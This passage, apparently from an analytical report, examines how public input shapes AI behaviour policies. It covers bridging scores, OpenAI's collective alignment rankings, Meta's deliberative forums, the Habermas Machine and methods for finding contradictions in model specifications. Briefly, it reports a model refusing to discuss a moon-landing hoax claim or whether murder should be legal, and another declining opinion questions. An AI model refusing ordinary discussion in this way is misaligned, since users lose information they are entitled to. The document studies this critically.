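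GAC(*s*) = P(agree with *s* | group 1) × P(agree with *s* | group 2) × … for every group

The score is 1 if everybody in every group agrees with the statement and 0 if at least one group has nobody who agrees. Ranking statements by support across differing groups instead of by total support is called bridging.

In an invented vote on the two rules for the sleepless user, group A has 70% of the voters and group B has 30%.

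| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should ask directly about suicide when a message might hint at it | 90% | 40% | 75% | 0.36 |
| The AI should give a crisis number whenever someone mentions dark thoughts | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The direct question wins on total votes, with 75% support (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). The crisis number wins on GAC, with 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) against 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4). Group size doesn't affect GAC. If 40% of group A and 90% of group B had supported the direct question, its share of all votes would have been 55%, but its GAC would still have been 0.36.

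There are good reasons to prefer the second statement if a policy has to be acceptable to people who disagree. But GAC doesn't measure which rule would save more lives. If group B voted against the direct question because they mistakenly feared that it plants the idea, their factual error counts as much in the formula as a difference in values would.

Polis groups people by how similarly they voted across many statements, not by shared experience such as mental illness. Someone who has lived with psychosis may agree with most other voters about honesty, respect and free speech. They would then be placed in a large group, where their objection to a single statement barely changes the group's percentage of agreement. Bridging therefore offers little protection to a minority with unusual knowledge of a particular subject, though it does protect a minority that differs from the majority on many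 subjects.

### From winning statements to a trained model

The researchers had no natural cut-off for GAC, so they based one on the principles that Anthropic was then using for Claude. They counted 95 distinct ideas in those principles and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which set the minimum score at 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length and density, partly because they had not changed the training method and did not want to risk it failing.

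With two groups, a statement could reach that score if about 85% of each group agreed, since 0.85 × 0.85 is roughly 0.72. Even if one group agreed unanimously, the other would need 72%. Both statements in the invented vote would have fallen far short, so neither would have given the model a principle about dark thoughts. A statement such as "The AI should be kind to people who are upset" would have passed easily. The median GAC among the real statements was 0.70, so the cut-off excluded more than half of them. A high cut-off keeps out rules that one group would resent, but the resulting policy gives the least guidance on questions where people disagree.

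The cut-off also looks more precise than the data allow. Each participant voted on only a fraction of the statements. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements left after moderation, each received about 139 votes, including about 49 from the smaller group. With 49 voters, an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of around ten percentage points. A statement that truly had 85% support in both groups could easily have scored 0.64 or 0.81, so chance probably decided whether some statements near the cut-off passed it.

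The researchers next split statements that contained several ideas and merged those with the same meaning. Two or three people did each task separately, then discussed and settled their differences. Anthropic's principles repeated some ideas (the word "harmless" appeared six times). The researchers avoided repetition in the public version so that an idea would not count for more just because many people had thought of it. They also gave every principle equal weight, although participants presumably cared about some more than others.

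Finally, the researchers rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, as Constitutional AI requires. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They changed as few words as possible, but the meaning shifts slightly. Two polite answers to the sleepless user may both meet the standard participants voted for, but the comparing model must still choose the more respectful one, and training pushes the chatbot towards it. This makes little difference for "respectful" but could matter more for "cautious", since the most cautious reply to almost any message about distress is to send the person elsewhere.

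The team trained one model on the public principles and another on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the pretraining data, the human feedback about helpfulness and the set of harmful prompts. This makes the comparison fair, though the researchers note that the model might have learned the public principles better from prompts chosen to suit them.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have made most of these choices differently. They might, for instance, have kept all the statements and used each one in training in proportion to its score. They published the votes and the code, so others can change the cut-off or the grouping and see which principles drop out.

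### Did the public's principles change the model?

The researchers found that about half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on being easy to understand, and it included flexibility towards people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on what it should avoid. Anthropic drew on sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The participants mostly wrote their own principles, although one borrowed from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

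People agreed more than one might expect. The researchers measured division with

polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25, as when 85% agree, 10% disagree and 5% pass. The researchers see this as a sign that public participation could cross partisan divides. Another explanation is that participants voted on general principles without seeing any answers that followed from them. The paper suggests showing people examples of model behaviour in future.

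The two models were equally capable. On a broad test of knowledge, the public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly and the other model 72.4%. On school mathematics the scores were 85.6% and 85.2%. When people chatted with both models at once and chose between their answers, they found no significant difference in helpfulness. For harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's principles scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. A lead of that size means winning about 53% of comparisons, and it was only just statistically significant. (The paper's results table labels this score "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher score as better.)

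The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested the models with questions that the accompanying text does not give enough information to answer. For example, a question might ask which of two people is forgetful when the text mentions only their ages. A biased model answers according to the stereotype. The public model showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories, with a comparatively large difference for disability. That fits the principle about people with disabilities, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they cannot be sure that repeating the training would produce the same gap.

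Across the political spectrum, the public model's answers to opinion polls matched Americans' views two to three percentage points less well than the other model's did. The researchers think this is because the public model declined more often to give an opinion. The weaker match does not necessarily count against the method, because people with strong political views may still want a chatbot that stays out of politics.

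In individual examples, the public model was more willing to engage. It explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was a hoax, and argued against the idea when asked whether murder should be legal. The other model refused to discuss either question. A similar difference in conversations about self-harm could be important, but the reported tests did not focus on people in distress. The researchers also had no method for directly measuring whether the model followed its principles. The experiment shows that a company can train a model on principles from the public and keep its abilities intact, but it gives much weaker evidence that participants got the behaviour they had voted for.

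The principles also came without instructions for resolving conflicts between them. If one principle is to respect a user's privacy and another is to prevent harm, the model has to decide for itself whether to question the sleepless user. According to the paper, such trade-offs need far more human input.

### Ranking answers

In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed both model behaviour and some proposed rules. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, these pilots had already influenced parts of the Model Spec, though they did not yet represent a broad range of views.

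In August 2025, OpenAI published a larger account of this work, which it calls collective alignment. About 1,000 people took part. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and originally came from more than 50. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language.

Participants did not read the Spec. OpenAI gave each of them five to twenty prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. One of the samples OpenAI released is a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Each prompt came with four answers, three that OpenAI generated to reflect different realistic opinions about how to respond and one from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the four and explained their ranking. They also scored rubric items that OpenAI had written and added some of their own.

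The researchers then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers accordingly. OpenAI calls this the Model Spec Ranker. On average, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

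OpenAI's account mentions pairwise preferences, which suggests that agreement means the share of pairs that a person and the ranker put in the same order. In an invented example, a participant ranks four replies to the sleepless user, which form six pairs. A ranker then ranks the same replies under the referral rule, which requires crisis contacts first.

| Answer | Participant | Ranker |
|---|---|---|
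| Asks what "dark thoughts" means, with no number | 1 | 3 |
| Gives a crisis number and recommends help | 2 | 1 |
| Gives sleep tips, with a crisis number at the end | 3 | 2 |
| Gives sleep tips only | 4 | 4 |

The participant and the ranker agree on four of the six pairs, or 67%. They agree that sleep tips alone are the worst answer, and that a reply with only a crisis number is better than one that puts the number last. Both disagreements concern the direct question, which is what a policy writer would most want to know about.

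Two rankings of four replies that differ only in the order of the top two agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. A chatbot sends only one reply, so two rankings can agree more than OpenAI's 80% average and still lead to different replies. Random rankings would agree on about half the pairs. Correcting for chance in the same way as kappa turns 80% into (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. It would help to know how often participants agreed with each other. If two participants typically agreed on 80% of pairs, the ranker predicted a participant's choices as well as another participant's ranking would. If they agreed on 95%, the Spec was missing something that nearly everyone wanted.

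The 80% figure may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion because of how the ranking model was trained. OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec. It may have ranked an answer highly because people tend to like such answers, not because of anything in the Spec. One way to check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Spec and see how far agreement falls. OpenAI says that using a different ranking model could also change the results.

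### From disagreements to proposals

Once the researchers had found where participants and the ranker disagreed, they tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec.

In the automated version, a reasoning model analysed the rankings and explanations and proposed new wording. The ranker then re-ranked the answers under the changed Spec, and the system kept the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI tried giving the reasoning model large batches of conversations, which might reveal broad patterns, and single conversations, which allowed closer analysis of details. Both produced much the same proposals.

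In the other version, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or did not address it.

In one conversation, the researcher-led approach picked up that participants would value a model that recognised indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI says that the automated method failed to catch this kind of nuance. It reports only one example and no overall count, so it is unclear how often the automated method misses such things. The sleepless user's message may contain an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and someone could die if the model misses it.

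The way the automated system chose proposals may have contributed. Suppose 10 prompts in 1,000 contain a veiled reference to suicide and 150 concern politics. A perfect rule about veiled references could raise average agreement by one percentage point at most, while a modestly better rule about politics could raise it by several. A system that keeps the proposals that raise the average most will favour those about politics. Weighting prompts by the harm a bad answer could do would reduce the problem, though someone would have to set the weights.

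OpenAI says that reading everything by hand will not work as the number of participants grows. With either approach, writing proposals also requires judgement. A participant might write, "It should have asked if he was OK." This could support a rule about ambiguous messages, a rule about all messages from distressed people, or no rule at all if the participant just found that reply cold. OpenAI accepts that moving from comments on one conversation to a general rule is "not an exact science". It says the only way to be certain would be to go back and ask people about the proposed change and its effects, which it did not do for the final proposals.

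### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. Suppose the Spec already required the model to "ask plainly", but the ranker accepted "How are you feeling today?" as plain enough. Adding the word "suicide" to the rule would be a clarification, while replacing the referral rule with the question rule would be a change of principle. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, especially those at "platform" level, then the highest. Public rankings therefore have the least influence on the rules that users cannot override.

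Company staff then reviewed the proposals, considering what participants wanted alongside safety policy, product changes already under way and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. They also considered dangers that someone comparing four answers would not see. For example, a participant might reasonably prefer a persuasive political message to a refusal without thinking about a campaign that sends a million such messages, each tailored to its reader.

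OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. The news site LLMBase reports in *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) that one result was updated guidance on political content. Two areas stood out among the changes that OpenAI did not adopt. These appear to have been tailored political persuasion and erotica, because OpenAI explains its caution by saying that participants judged answers without having to consider mass manipulation or the safety of children.

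These are fair reasons to hesitate. But OpenAI overruled participants on some of the subjects where they disagreed with it most, for reasons it had not given them. The researchers could have shown participants the argument about mass persuasion and asked them to rank the answers again. OpenAI would then have known whether they still disagreed after hearing its case, and would have had better support for its decision if most had changed their minds.

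OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Bridging, by contrast, uses disagreements to sort participants into groups. Because OpenAI's participants were in 19 countries, an average may hide national differences that would matter for a crisis message. OpenAI says a future version could define several defaults for people with different values, and it has released the data so that others can look for such differences.

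OpenAI does not appear to have published another round of public rankings as of early December 2026. In March 2026, it said it was still investing in collective alignment, but it released the October revision of the Spec without a new study of this kind. The company said in 2025 that it would need to make improvements, including giving participants more context and more time to deliberate.

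## What does deliberation add, and how can public and expert input be combined?

Participants in OpenAI's ranking study compared four answers and explained their choices, but never heard from anyone who disagreed. In deliberation, people learn about an issue, discuss it and weigh reasons before they judge.

A company can learn why people object to a rule, as well as how many do, by comparing their opinions before and after deliberation. Suppose 40 of 100 people oppose a rule that has the AI ask a sleepless user about suicide, and 25 of them drop their objection after seeing research on whether asking plants the idea. The company now knows that most of the opposition came from a factual worry, and can ask the other 15 what they object to. As in a Delphi study, the organisers should collect final opinions privately.

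### The main forms

A mini-public is a small group that organisers select to resemble a population and ask to deliberate on its behalf. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly, whose members hear evidence and then agree on recommendations. Over 1,000 assemblies and similar forums have taken place worldwide, according to demnext's *New Paper*. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. In total they spent over 1,000 hours on the assembly, or about 25 hours each, far longer than a survey takes.

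A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think about an issue if it had time to consider it, and doesn't require participants to agree. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced reading material, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

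Online collective dialogues are quicker. Hundreds of people type answers to open questions and vote on each other's answers, sometimes within an hour or two. But they never get to know each other, and nobody has to answer a follow-up question from someone who disagrees.

By 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy (Malkin and Alnemr, *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, 2024).

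### Did people change their minds at Meta's forums?

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a weekend deliberative poll on chatbot behaviour with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes video discussions run by software that managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet members. Participants rated proposals from 0 to 10 in surveys before and after the discussions. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without taking part in the discussions.

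The control group makes a large difference to the results. One proposal would let chatbots use a person's emotional cues to guide a conversation and offer support, provided that the user is told. Support rose in all four countries, for instance from 67% to 76% in Germany. The average ratings changed as follows:

| Country | Participants | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +0.40 | −0.22 | +0.62 |
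| Spain | +0.70 | +0.09 | +0.61 |
| United States | +0.12 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| Brazil | +0.48 | +0.49 | −0.01 |

Brazilian participants became more favourable to the idea by about half a point, but so did Brazilians who had not deliberated. Only the German and Spanish differences were statistically significant.

Americans moved most on whether chatbots should use past conversations without telling the user. Support fell from 44% to 34%, and the average rating fell by about 0.6 points more than in the control group. This was one of only four proposals out of 36 on which Americans shifted significantly relative to the control group, compared with seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. That makes 30 significant shifts across 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation probably changed some opinions. On most proposals, though, Meta would have learned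 much the same from an ordinary survey. The Stanford team thinks the unchanged opinions are informative too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

Some of the measured shifts may have causes other than deliberation. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum completed it, compared with 74% of the control group, so the two groups may have differed in patience or interest. In Germany, they differed significantly on 13 proposals before the forum. The largest German shift, on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country, was 1.0 point. About half of it came from a fall in the control group, which had started 0.7 points higher. Groups that start apart by chance tend to move closer in a second survey, even without a discussion.

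Meta has since held more of these forums, including one in October 2024 with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Participants favoured humanlike AI agents that respond to emotional cues, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if users could approve an action before the agent completed it. A policy writer can use a condition like this more easily than a plain yes or no. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide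 Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language. Stanford announced another forum for 2026, but does not appear to have published its results by early December.

### From public discussion to a medical policy

Participants in these forums rated proposals that other people had written. Konya and colleagues developed a process in which the public's own words become the policy, with experts revising it along the way. They tried it with Americans on three topics: medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. The policy on medical advice went through five steps.

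1. The organisers recruited 250 people through an online panel, roughly in line with the US census. Participants read about AI assistants and medical advice, answered open questions on a platform called Remesh, and voted on each other's answers.
2. Software picked out the answers with the broadest support across demographic groups. GPT-4 summarised them and drafted clauses. It then found the public answer that best supported each clause and estimated how strongly the answer implied it. An answer that implied a clause with a strength of 0.8 and had at least 60% agreement in every group gave the clause a score of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This usually produced 30 to 40 clauses, from which the facilitators chose 7 to 15.
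3. Doctors and other experts commented on the draft, and the facilitators revised it.
4. Another 250 people read the revised policy and explained what worried them. The facilitators revised it again and collected the most widely supported arguments for and against it.
5. A new sample of 1,000 people read the policy and the arguments, then voted on each clause and on the whole.

One draft clause told the model to "provide potential options based on scientific research from trusted sources", without defining a trusted source. A doctor pointed out that medicine has a rough hierarchy of evidence. The facilitators added a clause that puts medical societies' guidelines first, followed by meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, then single randomised trials and observational studies, with doctors' opinions last. The final version of the original clause forbids diagnosis and treatment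 advice, and calls for "a diverse range of relevant information" instead of "potential options". Konya and colleagues do not say whether the doctors or the public asked for the changes to the original clause.

Each run took about two weeks and included 1,500 or 1,600 people. The cost was around $10,000, which covers recruiting participants but not staff time. By comparison, a citizens' assembly can take months to arrange and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The medical policy had 75% support overall and 70% in the least supportive demographic group. The equivalent figures were 78% and 72% for the vaccine policy, and 81% and 75% for the policy on wars.

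### How max-min bridging finds common ground

The measure that Konya and colleagues used to pick answers in the second step is called max-min bridging agreement. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the shares of each group that agree with an answer, its score is the smallest of them:

*b* = min(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

The software ranks answers by score, so an answer does well only if even the least enthusiastic group likes it. In a hypothetical vote on the sleepless user, three equal-sized age groups respond to two statements.

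| Statement | Under 35 | 35 to 54 | 55 and over | All voters | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicide | 88% | 84% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| Give a crisis number | 68% | 72% | 74% | 71% | 68% |

The direct question has more support overall, but the crisis number wins under max-min. Polis's group-aware consensus formula multiplies the shares together, which puts the direct question ahead, 0.46 to 0.36. Two reasonable measures of common ground therefore lead to different rules.

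Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the least agreeable group completely determines a max-min score, and offer a more flexible formula. It averages the groups' agreement, giving group *j* the weight

*w*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ^β × e^(α(*b* − *a*ⱼ))

where *s*ⱼ is the group's share of the population. With α = 0 and β = 1, the result is ordinary overall support. As α grows, groups that agree less count for more, until only the lowest matters. In the invented vote, the two statements are level at 71% when α is 5. The choice of α is a judgement about how much one reluctant group should be able to hold back everyone else, and no amount of data will settle it.

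The scores are also less certain than they look. Each run had about 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 votes per answer, of which perhaps two came from people aged 18 to 24. Remesh uses a model to predict how each participant would have voted on the answers they didn't see, so a small group's "agreement" in the second step is mostly a prediction. The final vote doesn't have this problem, because at least 100 members of every group voted on the policy itself.

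### What does 75% support tell a company?

The medical policy had support across demographic groups, but support varied with people's attitudes to AI. Among participants who were more excited than concerned about AI, 87% supported it, compared with 54% of those who were more concerned than excited. The more concerned group made up 26% of the sample but 52% of Americans in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey. Weighting the results to match Pew's figures lowers overall support from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues warn that true support could be up to ten points lower than they measured.

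The public also voted on general clauses, and people who support the same clause may still disagree about difficult cases. Two clauses could apply to the sleepless user. One, with 76% support, requires the model to respond kindly to mental health crises such as suicidal thoughts, suggest a counsellor, therapist or helpline, and give contact details. This is much like the referral rule. The other, with 67% support, covers unclear situations that might be emergencies. The model must immediately ask whether the user is "in an urgent and life-threatening situation". This is closer to the question rule, but someone who has thought about suicide for months might truthfully answer no. Participants could support both clauses without deciding which one applies to "dark thoughts".

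People may also endorse a clause and dislike the answers it produces. The most popular clause in the medical policy, with 81% support, is that the model should always make clear that it isn't a qualified medical professional. Yet participants in PRISM tended to give real replies lower ratings for phrases that reminded them they were talking to an AI. The two studies involved different people and topics, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they support Huang and colleagues' suggestion of showing voters sample answers.

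The facilitators strongly influenced the result. They wrote the educational material, chose which clauses to keep, found experts through their personal networks and decided how to respond to comments. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant facilitators could undermine the process. The instructions to GPT-4 may also have influenced the result. They included two model clauses, one of which called for accurate and well-sourced information, and the finished policies cover sources extensively. Participants had raised that subject themselves, so the example may only have amplified it. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, from Reboot Democracy, argues that people should be able to trace an AI summary back to what the public said. Pairing each draft clause with a public answer is a step towards this, though it doesn't reveal ideas that GPT-4 left out.

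Nobody trained a model on any of the three policies as part of the study. The vote shows that most participants liked the text, but it doesn't show how a model following it would treat a person in distress, or whether people would have preferred a policy a few doctors had written quickly.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses AI to write statements on behalf of a group. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented the system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Science* in 2024. Participants write down their opinions. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly participants would endorse each one. Participants then criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

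*Habermolt* (2026) describes a large British study in which people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who did at just over 56%. The preference suggests that many people felt the AI statements represented them, but, as with the Polis vote, statements that win broad support may be too general to guide a model.

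*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses a related criticism from Volpe, who thinks that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself and points out that Habermas never argued that discussion should aim at consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes a practical limit, that the system doesn't inform participants about the subject. For a medical policy, somebody would have to inform them first.

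A follow-up essay about the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), takes a broader view of common ground, in which a statement could record disagreement as well as agreement. For the sleepless user, it might read, "We agree that the model should ask what the user means. We disagree about giving a crisis number straight away." That would be much more useful to drafters, who could then ask clinicians what happens when people see the number.

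### Can AI save people the time?

An AI mediator can summarise thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that take on part of this work by deliberating on a person's behalf. The 746 participants preferred this to giving their views to a single model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. Agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative also gained influence, which would reward people who know how to write such instructions.

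Replacing the participants with AI agents looks less promising. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested 498 agents built from the survey records of people in a real deliberative poll, held in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Organisers might use a simulated panel to test their questions, but they couldn't treat its conclusions as the public's.

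AI may be more useful for preparing people to talk to each other. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups whose members had first thought the issue through with an AI guide converged more in their views during discussion than other groups did. The guide did not appear to push opinions in a particular direction. Whether this convergence is an improvement depends on why people changed their views.

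Arranging assemblies in tiers, as Feng and colleagues suggested for AI policy, is another way to involve more people. Many local assemblies discuss an issue, then send their conclusions or some of their members to a central one. This keeps each discussion small, but information can get lost between tiers. Suppose nine assemblies of nine people each vote on the question rule and report only whether it passed. If it wins 5 to 4 in five assemblies and gets no votes in the other four, it passes with the support of 25 out of 81 people. Local assemblies should therefore report their vote counts and reasons as well as the verdict.

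Some people would skip assemblies for now because they are too slow. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global online consultation through the big AI platforms, since ChatGPT alone has over a billion monthly users. This would reach far more people than any assembly, but the companies would host a debate about their own products.

### Who should go first?

Clinicians could first draft several workable rules, perhaps in a live workshop, and a mini-public could then choose between them. That way, the public wouldn't have to debate rules that are illegal or impossible. But the experts would also decide which options the public considers. For example, if every draft has the model assess the user's risk, the public can't choose a rule without that assessment.

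In Konya and colleagues' process, the public first sets the agenda and experts then improve the draft. Experts might change the substance while editing the wording. The second public review and the final vote guard against this, but only if voters can see what the experts changed.

An expert panel and a mini-public could work in parallel, considering the same scenarios separately and then comparing conclusions. Neither would be influenced by the other's first draft, so the differences would show where they really disagree. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a similar exercise with two public groups, in which the organisation ran a round of its Global Dialogues alongside the 2025 forum on AI agents. Someone still has to merge the results, and two exercises cost more than one.

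For a subject like suicide, a mixture of public and expert input seems best. People who have been in crisis and members of the public could describe what they want from a chatbot, clinicians could turn this into two or three safe options, and a mini-public could hear the evidence and choose one. The clinicians would then check the final wording, and any substantive change would go back to the mini-public.

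### Who should have the last word?

The answer depends on the question, and one rule can raise several.

| Question about the sleepless user | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| How often does "dark thoughts" mean suicidal thoughts? | Clinicians and researchers, from data |
| Can the model tell this user from a novelist? | Engineers, after testing |
| Is it worth questioning many people needlessly to find one who is suicidal? | A mini-public that has heard the evidence |
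| Does the question sound like an accusation? | People who have had suicidal thoughts |

By this reasoning, popularity shouldn't decide every clause. The doctors' ranking of medical evidence had only 64% support, one of the lowest figures in the medical policy. But whether a meta-analysis is usually more reliable than one doctor's opinion is a factual question, so the clause should stay even if it is less popular.

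The clause about always stating that the model isn't a doctor raises a factual question and a question about values. Researchers can test whether the reminder makes distressed people leave the conversation. If it does, the 81% who supported it should see the evidence and vote again. They might still want the reminder, because they think people have a right to know what they are talking to.

Bridging gives little protection to people with a rare condition. People who have had psychosis could never outvote everyone else, so they should be able to send back a clause about delusions and give their reasons.

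A company also cannot defer to experts who disagree about values, as the three psychiatrists did about disclaimers. A mini-public could hear from all three and then decide how much a missing disclaimer matters.

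## How is a finished policy tested?

Once the clinicians and the mini-public have settled on the question rule, the company still needs to test whether the wording is clear and fits the rest of the policy, whether the model follows it, whether experts who did not help write it think the answers are good, and whether the answers leave users better off. A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the model might ask every sleepless user about suicide, as the rule requires, and clinicians might approve of every answer, but half the users might leave and never return.

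### Contradictions in the text

Someone who reads a long policy section by section can easily miss a conflict between two rules that are far apart. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched for such conflicts in the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They divided the Spec into 405 rules, each with an authority level, a condition for when it applies and the behaviour it calls for. The question rule, for example, applies when a user's words could mean either low mood or suicidal thinking, and calls for a plain question.

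The researchers grouped related rules and had a model, Claude Opus 5, examine each group. They compared only rules at the same authority level, because a higher-level rule overrides a lower one. To report a contradiction, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, explain why no answer could obey both, and show that nothing else in the text resolved the conflict. It reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers accepted five. The search cost about $56. When the researchers instead gave the model the entire document and asked for contradictions, it reported 16, all of which the reviewers rejected. Often the model had overlooked an exception a few lines away.

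One of the five reports concerns a distressed parent who describes behaviour that puts their child at risk, then writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule says the model "may" be polite to avoid worsening a user's worries about their self-image, while another forbids flattery. Because the first rule only permits politeness, a model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule. This is hardly a contradiction by the researchers' own definition, but it does show that the Spec doesn't clearly distinguish kindness from flattery. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally. It has since rewritten the Spec, so some of the conflicts may no longer exist.

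A company can also look for weak spots by watching what models do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, took a list of 3,307 values, paired them at random and had models write messages that forced a choice between the two. Twelve models answered each message. Another model then scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations:

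D = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

For the sleepless user, the values might be privacy and preventing harm. If five models score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 on preventing harm, the standard deviation is about 2, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5.

The researchers reasoned that if models from one company disagree widely, the policy may not make clear how they should respond. They tested this on five OpenAI models, with three other models acting as judges and voting on whether each answer complied with the Model Spec. All five models failed on 9.7% of the messages they disagreed on most, compared with 0.7% of those they disagreed on least. If five very different answers all break a policy, perhaps no answer can comply with it. However, Xie and colleagues point out that models may also disagree because of differences in training or ability, and that this method will miss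 a flaw that every model handles the same way.

The stress test also found rules that were too loose. In one example, a user wanted to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and the judges passed every answer. Similarly, the referral rule and the question rule lead to different answers to the sleepless user, but a policy that said only "Do not encourage self-harm" would approve both.

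The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. They disagreed, for instance, about whether an educational example of how banks assess loans needed a disclaimer, much as the three psychiatrists had disagreed about disclaimers in mental health. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disputes to find the rules that need a definition or an example. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rewriting an ambiguous rule repeatedly until models apply it more consistently. Someone still has to check that each rewrite keeps the drafters' intended meaning.

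### Which principles are worth keeping?

Training a model on every possible set of principles would cost too much, so it helps to compare principles before training. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this and for checking whether the trained model follows each principle.

1. They collected 495 statements about how AI should behave, from sources that included Anthropic's constitution, the public's contributions to the Polis experiment and psychological theories of values. They kept 185.
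2. A model rewrote each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", and the researchers corrected the results by hand.
3. They took 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two answers. A small model, Llama-3-8B, chose again by following each principle in turn, and the researchers counted how often its choice matched the human one.
4. They linked principles that tended to pick the same answers, then removed those that added little.

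The average principle matched 57.8% of human choices, while guessing would match about half. Principles phrased as what an answer should do had 27% higher odds of a match than those phrased as what it should avoid, enough to raise a 55% match rate to about 61%.

Matching human preferences does not make a principle right. A principle urging caution over medical advice matched only 51.3% of choices, barely above chance, but people may like answers that give them medical advice, including answers a doctor would reject.

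The researchers then trained one model on 58 of Anthropic's principles and another on 15 that their method had selected from the 58. The model trained on 15 did at least as well on most safety tests. It was better at resisting attempts to trick it into breaking its rules (0.68 against 0.58 on the benchmark's scale) but slightly worse at refusing harmful requests.

For the final check, a judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from, one principle at a time. The model trained on all 58 principles won 62% of comparisons on medical caution but only 25% on putting humanity first. It won 46% on average across the 58 principles, so it had become slightly worse by the standards in its own constitution.

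Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that trained models follow prohibitions better than positive principles, while positive principles match human preferences better. But the prohibitions were also often more concrete, and all the training conversations came from a dataset about avoiding harm. The lowest-scoring principle, on ethical sensitivity, was worded as a prohibition. A drafting team should therefore find out which rules its own model has failed to learn, rather than turn every rule into a prohibition.

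### Does the model follow the policy?

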